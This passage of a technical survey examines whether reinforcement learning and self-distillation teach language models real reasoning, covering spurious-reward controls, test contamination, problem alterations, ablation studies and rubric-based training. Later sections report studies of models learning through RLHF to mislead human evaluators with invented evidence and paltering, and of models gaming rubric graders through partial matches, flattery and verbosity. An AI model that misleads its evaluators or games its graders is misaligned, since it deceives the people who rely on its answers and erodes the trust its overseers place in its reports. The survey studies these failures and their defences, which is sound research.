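An idealized reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the teacher-to-student probability ratio raised to a power (here 0.1), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The teacher almost never makes the mediocre attempt, so the ratio for that attempt is very small and the student's probability of making it drops steeply. Rescaling then raises the probabilities of the other two attempts, largely in proportion to what they already were, and the bad attempt was more likely than the good one. The student's average score therefore falls, even though the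 teacher's is much higher.

Using forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL when the teacher is fixed, solves this problem. An idealized step then moves each of the student's probabilities the same fraction of the way to the teacher's, 10% in this example. The student's average score also moves 10% of the way to the teacher's, from 0.450 to 0.466, so a teacher that scores higher than the student always raises the student's score.

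Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO and OPSD compare the teacher and the student one token at a time, ignoring how an early token affects what comes later. Suppose the teacher gives equal probability to two opening steps, but one of them leads to a calculation that the student gets wrong. A token-by-token comparison penalizes the later errors but not the choice that led to them. In a two-step example from the paper, learning of this kind stays at an average score of 1/3, while a method that takes later disagreement into account reaches 2/5. Their method, DistIL, combines forward cross-entropy with a penalty on each token for the average disagreement that follows it.

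DistIL did somewhat better than SDPO in experiments. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. The researchers also trained models on 738 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 512 attempts. GRPO did not change the models' scores, and SFT on the solutions lowered most of them. On AIME 2025, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4B model and 1.4 points with an 8B one.

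The guarantee doesn't cover every failure in the control experiments. Ichihara et al. and Zhang et al. used a version of forward KL, and correct solutions still added little, or less than irrelevant ones. The proof also assumes that the student can shift its probabilities as the teacher does without seeing what the teacher saw. The student could meet that condition on a single training problem by memorizing the solution, but this wouldn't help with a new problem.

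A later proposal, *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), comes closer to addressing this difficulty by considering how much each of the teacher's suggestions helps the student. Its loss encourages tokens that raise the student's own expected score and discourages those that lower it. A clever substitution may be an excellent step for a teacher that knows where it leads, but it doesn't help a student that can't finish the argument. Measuring each suggestion's effect directly would take a lot of compute, because the student would have to continue from every one.

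### Using the solution only to judge progress

A solution can also guide training without the student imitating a model that has seen it. *Le Critique* (2026) goes back to PPO's second model, the *value function*, which predicts the final score from an unfinished attempt. To improve these predictions, the paper gives the value function a reference solution, or other attempts at the problem with their scores, while the student still gets only the problem. For example, a value function that has the solution to a half-finished Sudoku can compare the digits filled in so far with the correct ones, instead of having to solve the puzzle first.

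The privileged information then reaches the student only as a number. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the student writes $3x + 4 - 5 = 22$, that step gets an advantage of about −0.4. If the student next writes "Wait", and attempts that continue this way often recover, the prediction might rise to 0.4, giving the word an advantage of +0.3. A teacher that has seen the solution might discourage the same word, because its probabilities reflect what it would write itself rather than what helps the student.

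*Le Critique* reports better RL training on several reasoning tasks, although its method requires running a second model. But a value function predicts how well this particular student will do, so it can't replace a teacher on problems the student never solves. On those problems, an accurate value function predicts 0 at every token, so no step earns credit.

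## What evidence separates a real gain from mimicry?

In some self-distillation experiments, students improved at least as much when their teacher was given the solution to a different problem as when it was given the correct solution. Without that control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the correct solutions. A similar control in RL is to assign the scores at random and keep everything else the same.

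### Scores from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a fixed set of problems and varied only the scoring rule. One rule gave every attempt a 50% chance of scoring 1, whatever it contained. Another used problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and gave a 1 to attempts that repeated that answer. A third rewarded any attempt that put its final answer in a box.

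The model solved about 49% of MATH-500 before training. After 300 steps, its score had risen by these amounts:

| What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

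Scoring attempts by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct scores did, so knowing which answers were right added only about eight of the 29 points. Changing the coin's odds made little difference, except that training did nothing when no attempt could get a 1. That exception follows from GRPO's formula, which gives every attempt an advantage of 0 when all scores are equal.

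The result depended heavily on the test. On AIME 2024, random scores raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct scores raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct scores had a clear advantage. The other scoring rules changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem in 30.

The gains also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight other models, and the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the scores were random or wrong. Two published methods that needed very few correct answers also produced large gains on Qwen models and often none on others. Many RL papers at the time tested only Qwen models, so their results couldn't have shown this difference.

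### What a coin toss could teach

Training may have amplified a method the model already used successfully. Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with meaningless scores, around 90% or more of the answers contained code. Prompting the model to write code also raised its accuracy.

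But more frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have lifted the score to only 60.9%. Training with the coin toss raised the score to about 71%. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or something else changed.

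Random scores push each token up as often as down, so it is also unclear why they would amplify anything. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. A token that has risen past its limit gets no more upward pushes but still gets downward ones, and the reverse holds for a token that has fallen too far. But with a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit affects it, so the net push is upward and strengthens what the model already preferred.

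*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. When the same model was trained with random scores, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The paper also calculates that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less persuasive than the experiment, because with random scores the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its effects partly cancel. Over 1,000 updates, random pushes of size 17 typically add up to about 540, while pushes of size 1 in the same direction add up to 1,000.

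Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random scores do less damage to stronger models. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ attempts in a group are correct. Accurate scores would give the correct attempts a certain total credit above the group's average, and random scores take away, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The average loss of credit, $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, is 4 in a group of $G=16$ attempts if $n_c=8$ are correct, and 3 if 12 are. This smaller loss may explain why training is steadier and less harmful for strong models. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the loss equals all the credit that accurate scores would have given, leaving no useful signal on average.

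### Problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected *contamination*, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data. They gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether the models could complete the question. From "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?", word for word, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

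The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly with 40% of each question's text missing, while Llama answered 2.4%. It is hard to see how a model could do that by reasoning. But this test has to hide enough of the text. With 80% of each question visible, even Llama correctly filled in the rest of three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, presumably because their endings were predictable.

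To see what random scores do without leaked problems, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions such as

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.00037$$

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 mathematical expressions and tested it on 300 others of the same length. With accurate scores, the model improved steadily, and its average result rose above its best of 16 attempts before training. With random scores, training was unstable and produced little improvement. When the researchers rewarded bad answers and penalized good ones, performance collapsed. They concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

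That claim goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with decimals. The scoring also differed, because the model almost never got every digit right and Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers. For the expression above, an answer of 8586, which ignores the whole middle term, would score 0.9998. AIME 2025 is more similar to MATH-500, and the random scores did lose most of their effect there.

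Some of the gain on MATH-500 may not have come from learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with a prompt in the standard chat format than with the bare problem. Wu and colleagues observe that RL largely brought the model up to the level it had already reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require a larger gain than a simple change of prompt produces without training.

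These problems also affect the earlier evidence, since many of the studies of critiques and hints tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. Contamination may not cancel out even when two methods start from the same model. The coin-toss reward beat the reward for boxed answers by 7.6 points, although neither reward depended on whether the answer was correct. A gap of that size between two training methods on this test therefore doesn't show that one of them taught more mathematics. Results on newer competitions, or on Llama models, are safer evidence.

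### New problems and random scores

Leaked test problems aren't enough to produce the effect either. Chen and colleagues used random scores to train a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. (They had switched clipping off, and the run later collapsed, but a run with clipping also improved.) A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, gained much less. These results don't rule out that leaks are necessary, because they report that the Llama model's base and its teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500.

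*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the stronger counterexample. It tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training, on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Near the start of pretraining, neither accurate nor random scores helped. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Accurate scores raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random scores by 4.3. The developers then continued training on a smaller, selected mixture of data. Shortly into this stage, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random scores added an average of 26.8 points.

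Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four finished, on average, not far from where they had started. That average was also the best result among 12 copies from this stage. The average effect of random scores ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across the copies and exceeded 10 at only three of them. A researcher who ran the control once could have drawn almost any conclusion. Reporting only the best run would also be misleading, because choosing it requires the correct answers, which the control was meant to remove.

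Two further experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring copies of the model on identical attempts with identical random scores. The later copy gained an average of 4.5 points against the earlier copy's 0.6 with one set of attempts, and 13.7 against 2.9 with another. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, since the same wrong attempts received high scores by chance in both cases. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced every training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%.

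The model could become much better at arithmetic problems without seeing any in RL or getting any information about which answers were right. Training must have changed how it responded to the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, perhaps a more reliable way of writing out answers the model could already produce. Testing on new problems rules out remembered answers, but the selected data may well have included many similar exercises.

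*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in scoring, treats the cause of these gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a gain like OLMo's is unaided and carries over to new problems, but feedback didn't produce it. The only way to tell how much of a gain comes from feedback is to run the same training several times without useful feedback and subtract the gain from those runs. For OLMo at the end of pretraining, this leaves about 75 points, which is strong evidence that the model learned something from the scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it leaves about eight points.

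A refined control would shuffle the real scores among the attempts at each problem. This keeps the number of 1s for each problem the same and removes only the link between each score and its attempt. An equivalent control for critiques would give the model a critique of an attempt it didn't make.

### Changing the problem

A model may also do well on new problems because they resemble old ones closely enough for a familiar pattern to work. The usual test is to alter a problem the model can solve. For example, the original problem might give a triangle $ABC$ with a right angle at $B$, $AB = 3$ and $BC = 4$, so $AC = 5$ by the Pythagorean theorem.

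| What changes | New version | Correct answer | Answer that suggests a copied pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | $AB = 5$ and $BC = 12$ | 13 | 5 |
| Names | Triangle $PQR$, right angle at $Q$, $PQ = 3$, $QR = 4$ | $PR = 5$ | Anything else |
| Irrelevant detail | "A point $D$ lies 2 units from $A$" | 5 | Any answer that uses the 2 |
| Roles | The right angle is at $A$ | $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ | 5 |
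| Conditions | The angle at $B$ is 60° | $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ | 5 |
| Combination | $AC$ is the diameter of a circle; find its area | $25\pi/4 \approx 19.6$ | 5 |

Changing names or adding an irrelevant point doesn't change the solution, so a drop in performance on these versions suggests mimicry. Changing a role or condition keeps nearly all the wording but changes the mathematics, so it is the best way to catch a model that reacts to key phrases. The combined version tests whether the model can use the theorem as one step among others.

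In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran tests much like the "conditions" and "roles" versions. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to a triangle, varied the angle at $B$, and measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no". When the question contained the words "right angle", models leaned towards "yes" even if the angle wasn't 90°. Whether "yes" is wrong depends on the exact wording of the question, because a triangle with 60° at $B$ can still have a right angle at another corner. The second test avoids this problem by asking about one angle at a time, after describing a circle with centre $O$, a diameter $AC$, another point $B$ on the circle and a tangent $AP$. Only $OAP$ and $ABC$ are right angles among those tested, but models also said yes to others, apparently because the text mentions a tangent. SFT on ordinary worked solutions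 made this worse.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a worked solution shows how a theorem is used but not when it applies. They therefore rewrote the training material as descriptions of theorems, each with its conditions, counterexamples, and a list of which object plays which role. Training on these descriptions raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 30.6% to 39.4%, whereas SFT on the original solutions lowered it to 23.4%. Two other language models also did better with the descriptions than with the solutions. Llama seems to have memorized little of MATH-500, which makes the result more believable than it would be for Qwen. But MATH-500 has fixed wording, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models are still misled by the phrase "right angle". We also can't infer much about the leading systems of 2026 from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

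A model may score lower on altered problems because they are harder. The 60° triangle, for example, requires the law of cosines, which a model may not know well. Testing the model before training as well helps account for this difference. Suppose training raises accuracy from 40% to 70% on the original problems and from 35% to 50% on the altered ones. The altered problems were a little harder from the start, but accuracy on them rose by 15 points instead of 30, so about half of the improvement carried over.

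Averages can also hide inconsistency. A model that scores 80% on each of five versions of a problem set may solve the same four-fifths of the problems every time, or it may fail different problems in each version. If its failures were independent, it would solve only about a third of the problems in all five versions. Counting only the problems solved in every version comes closer to what people mean by understanding a theorem.

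Testing whether a model can combine skills requires a separate test, and generated problems suit it because their length can vary freely. Wu and colleagues partly tested this with arithmetic. Qwen could already do single steps reliably, and RL with accurate scores improved its performance on chains of five and ten steps. But they trained and tested on chains of the same length. Training on five steps and testing on ten would show more clearly whether the model had learned to build chains or had only adapted to one problem length.

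Any kind of alteration eventually stops being a good test. Once testers routinely add irrelevant details to problems, developers can train models on similar problems, and the models can learn to ignore an odd sentence as another familiar pattern.

### Changing the working

A model can also solve every version of a problem while writing steps that have nothing to do with how it got the answer. Researchers can tell whether the steps are valid by reading them, but to find out whether the model used them, they have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

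Suppose the model solves $3(x+4) - 5 = 22$ by writing "$3(x+4) = 27$, so $x+4 = 9$ and $x = 5$". There are several ways to interfere:

- **Cut it short.** Stop after $3(x+4) = 27$ and demand an answer at once. If the model still answers 5, it may not have needed to write the later steps.
- **Plant an error.** Change the 27 to 30 and let the model continue. A model that relies on its working should get $x + 4 = 10$ and answer 6.
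- **Replace it with filler.** Put meaningless symbols of the same length in place of the steps. If accuracy holds up, the model was benefiting from extra computation and not from what it wrote.
- **Reword it.** Keep the mathematics and change the phrasing. A large effect would suggest that the answer depended on something other than the stated steps.

Nadgir and colleagues planted errors in this way when they changed operations at random in their equation-solving experiment.

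The best and worst outcomes can look alike. If the model still answers 5 after someone plants the 30, it may have ignored its working, or it may have checked the line against the original equation and corrected it. A model that has learned to check itself should become *less* sensitive to planted errors. Evaluators therefore need to read what the model writes next and count the attempts that openly correct the mistake separately from those that reach 5 without explanation.

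A capable model can solve this equation without writing anything, so its written steps may not affect its answer here, even if they would be essential on a harder problem. Interventions are most informative on problems that the model can't solve when told to answer immediately. Planted text also differs from what the model would have written, and the model may react to how unusual it is. Finally, a model could rely completely on its written steps even if the method in them is faulty.

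Running the same interventions before and after training shows what a training method changed. If the share of answers that follow a planted error rises from 20% to 70%, the model's answers depend more on its reasoning steps than they did before. If the share falls, counting how often the model openly corrects the error shows whether the change is an improvement.

### Looking inside the model

Interventions can also target the network itself. A transformer contains many *attention heads*, small components that each pick out information from earlier tokens and pass it on. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared which heads matter in models before and after training on reasoning. They estimated how strongly each connection between components affected the model's output, kept the most important connections as a *circuit*, and looked for heads in the trained model's circuit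 that were not in the original's.

When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to copy long solutions with SFT, many new attention heads joined the circuit, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed. When they instead scored the model's own answers with GRPO on the same dataset, fewer heads joined, and they came and went as the average score rose and fell. Park and colleagues connect this with the view that RL mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has. The link is suggestive at best, because a small change could produce a new ability if it connected two parts that had never worked together, and a large one might only change the style of the answers.

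This method may pick out heads that make a model sound as though it is thinking, because the researchers found the circuits by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers. The reasoning model's openings included "Okay, so I have this problem", while the original model's included "To determine the molecular".

Switching heads off should help to decide this. If the new heads do the reasoning, accuracy ought to fall without them. Park and colleagues set the output of selected heads to zero in two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1:

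| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B | New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| 1.5B | Heads from the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
| 1.5B | Heads used for trivia questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B | New "reasoning" heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
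| 7B | Heads from the original model's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |
| 7B | Heads used for trivia questions | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

The smaller model got worse without the new heads, but on AIME 2024 it solved only one fewer of the 30 problems, and on AMC its score fell more without the old heads than without the new ones. The larger model solved four more AIME 2024 problems without its reasoning heads. Chance could explain much of these differences. If a model had a 45% chance of solving each problem, two runs of the same unchanged model would differ by at least four problems about a third of the time. Park and colleagues say that the results consistently show a loss, which is true only of the smaller model.

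Removing about ten of the heads that appeared during SFT had a much larger effect, often taking scores close to zero. This proves that the model needed those heads, but not that it used them for reasoning, since removing the trivia heads also reduced the 1.5B model's score to zero. Some heads may be necessary for writing any sensible text. Switching off the same number of heads at random would give a fairer baseline.

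The researchers also identified attention heads that had appeared during GRPO on grade-school problems, and adjusted the corresponding heads in the model as it was before GRPO. Amplifying them by 30% raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, while halving them raised it from 56 to 63. If these heads simply supported mathematical reasoning, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

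Other studies of model internals look for memory or rules instead. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for where in Qwen's layers training with meaningless scores triggers memorized answers. Peng and colleagues found that updating only the *MLP layers*, the parts of a transformer that process each token's information separately, worked almost as well as updating everything (38.0% against 39.4% on MATH-500 for the 3B Llama model). They take this as a sign that the theorems are stored there, but it shows only that changing those layers is enough to produce the gain.

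Internal evidence is currently more useful for checking an explanation than for proving that a model reasons. It would be more convincing if researchers predicted which problems, such as those with a changed condition, a model would fail without certain attention heads, and then found that pattern on a few hundred new problems.

### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved problems guard against copying better than problems that are merely new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, some of them still open. If a model proves one of the open ones and mathematicians or a proof-checking program confirms the argument, the model can't have copied the whole proof from its training data.

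However, the system may have copied most of the proof. A problem can stay on a list of open questions because whoever keeps the list hasn't heard of the paper that solved it, or because no one has noticed that the answer follows quickly from a published result in another field. Finding such a connection is valuable, and many mathematicians would call it reasoning, but it is closer to applying a known method than a headline about an unsolved problem suggests. A careful assessment includes searching the literature after the proof appears, when people know what to look for.

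The number of attempts also matters. If a system finds one proof after making 1,000 attempts at each of 500 problems, that shows it can occasionally succeed, as a high pass@k does, but is little evidence of how it would do on the next problem. Reports of successes therefore need to include the failures. They also need to state what people contributed, since a mathematician who suggests the key lemma has given the model a hint.

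Even an impressive, well-documented success on an open problem doesn't show which kind of feedback made it possible. A leading system may have learned from worked solutions, scores, critiques and hints, in proportions its developer doesn't publish, and it may use search programs or other tools while it works, so outsiders can't separate the effects of these. To credit one kind of feedback, researchers would have to compare two models whose training differs only in that feedback, giving both the same open problems and the same number of attempts. Both models might well solve none of them, which is why the controlled evidence comes from easier problems.

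An open problem can also help distinguish reasoning from mimicry only once, because after its proof is published, later models may have seen it in training.

### Tests and their limits

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled scores, over several runs | That the same gain would have come without useful feedback | What the useful feedback taught |
| Several model families | A quirk of one family's earlier training | Quirks that the families share |
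| Problems written after training | Memorized answers | Practice on very similar problems |
| New numbers, names or irrelevant details | Dependence on one exact wording | Dependence on a familiar type of problem |
| New conditions or roles | Reacting to key phrases | Whether a failure comes from the pattern or from harder mathematics |
| Combined or longer problems | Skills that work only in isolation | Whether training created the component skills |
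| Changes to the written working | Purely decorative steps | Whether the steps are sound, and whether a stable answer reflects checking or indifference |
| Switching internal components off | That the components are irrelevant to the score | Whether they serve reasoning, style or basic language |
| Problems with no known solution | Copying a complete solution | Which part of the training deserves the credit |

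## Can feedback teach reasoning where answers cannot be checked?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, because a program can check the answers. That isn't possible for an essay on free will, a short story, a business strategy or a new framing of a research question. A strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the result depends partly on luck. Philosophers still disagree about questions that are more than two thousand years old. Feedback on this kind of work therefore has to be a judgement by a person or a language model.

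RL makes a judge's mistakes matter more. In mathematics, sound working is almost always rewarded more often than unsound working, so training makes it more common. But if a judge approves 60% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, because the unsound ones are worded more confidently, training will make sound arguments rarer. Less seriously, the model may learn the judge's preferences, perhaps for short paragraphs or cautious conclusions, while its reasoning stays the same.

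### Learning to convince people

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's judgements, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. (This is not the Wen of the CoT-Pass@K paper.) The researchers used two tasks with known answers and hid the answers from the evaluators, so the researchers could tell when a model had misled someone.

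In the first task, a 7B Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a 7B programming model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

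The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

| Task and source of scores | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
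| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On questions with two options, the evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise.

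The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. The question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The programming model wrote more tangled code, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, the evaluators rejected the untrained model's program because it failed their first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%.

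When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models answered correctly more often and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so RL itself did not cause the problem.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming scores came from tests rather than people. A program earned a 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, which was meant to mimic how the students checked code. This score's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between the students' own verdicts (0.63).

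*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). These results describe how the model communicates. Unlike Wen and colleagues' results, they don't include a count of correct answers.

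The researchers in the 2024 study could detect the problem only because the questions had known answers. If a model learned to defend a bad theory of consciousness in the same way, approval would rise as it did in the study, but researchers would have no answer key to show that the theory was no better.

### Scoring with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points. It replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, use rubrics both as hints and as the basis of scores. Their method is called Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning, or RuscaRL. For a request to introduce the idea of reinforcement learning, they give these examples of criteria:

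| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives a step-by-step analysis with a complete logical structure | +3 |
| Explains the key elements: agent, environment and reward | +6 |
| Confuses the roles of the environment and the reward | −7 |

A training step early in the run goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of eight answers, with different numbers of criteria in the prompt. If the rubric has seven criteria, the first answer gets all seven as hints, the second gets six, and so on down to the eighth, which gets none.
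2. A second language model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. The training program adds up the points and divides by the total available for good features, which is 9 in the example. An answer with both good features scores 1. If it also confuses the environment with the reward, it scores 2/9, or about 0.22.
4. GRPO compares the eight scores. It trains the model to produce the better answers from the request alone, even if the model wrote them with hints.

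As in the mathematical methods, the hints then go away. At progress $t$, which runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, the program multiplies the share of criteria shown by

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}$$

With the best settings the researchers found, $\alpha = 125$ and $t_0 = 0.2$, this factor falls from 92% to 8% between 18% and 22% of the way through training. The hints therefore disappear quite suddenly, and the model practises without them for more than three-quarters of the run. Slower schedules and showing the full rubric throughout both worked less well.

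The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HealthBench-500 consists of medical conversations and comes with its own rubrics. MedQA is a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and the last two columns are for writing tests.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | MedQA | WritingBench | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 61.8 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4.1's answers | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 45.3 |
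| RL on rubric scores | 52.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 38.8 |
| RL with the full rubric always in the prompt | 36.8 | 57.9 | 45.9 | 38.3 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 63.5 | 56.1 | 38.6 |
| SFT, then RuscaRL | 56.9 | 61.6 | 67.0 | 43.9 |

On HealthBench, the scores alone added 28.6 points, and temporary hints added another 4.4. On both writing tests, copying GPT-4.1's answers worked better than RuscaRL. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger writer than the 7B model and had the rubrics when it wrote the examples, so this comparison favours copying. Still, RuscaRL's gain on Creative Writing was only about a point.

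The medical results also show how narrow a rubric score can be. The trained 7B model scored 56.4 on HealthBench-500, above GPT-4.1's 47.9, but it scored only 63.5 on MedQA, where GPT-4.1 scored 92.4. The two results can differ because a good consultation involves more than recalling facts. But training raised the model's score by 33 points on HealthBench-500 and by less than two on MedQA, which suggests that the model mostly learned what a good medical answer should contain and gained little medical knowledge.

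Zhou and colleagues also report that RuscaRL's best answer out of 2,048 scored higher than the best from the original model or from ordinary rubric training, and they conclude that RuscaRL expanded what the model can do. But the highest-scoring answer may be one that the grader overrates. If all 2,048 answers were equally good and the grader's scores varied around the correct score with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score would be about 17 points too high. This inflation affects every model in the comparison, so it doesn't explain RuscaRL's lead.

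### How models game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

With the weak grader, training scores climbed steeply while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria the grader had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Some of this rise could be noise, since a grader's random errors make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But random errors alone wouldn't keep pushing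 the training score up. With the stronger grader, the share of new credits rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of roughly equal size. For example, a rubric might require an answer to say that ibuprofen lowers fever *and* that people with kidney disease should avoid it. These made-up answers show each kind of error:

- **Part of the requirement.** The answer mentions only the fever, and the grader gives full credit.
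- **Unstated content.** The answer says "check with your doctor first", and the grader assumes that this covers kidney disease.
- **The wrong level of detail.** The answer discusses painkillers and organ damage in general, and the grader accepts that as close enough.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Other exploits depend more on tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness. It also introduces a test bed in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader and study how a model comes to exploit it.

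In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the score at every step. The program ignores the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, which keeps the scores comparable. It can also drop near-duplicate criteria together. With three near-duplicates and a 50% dropout rate, independent choices would remove all three only 12.5% of the time.

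They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, as an independent judge. These are the independent judge's scores:

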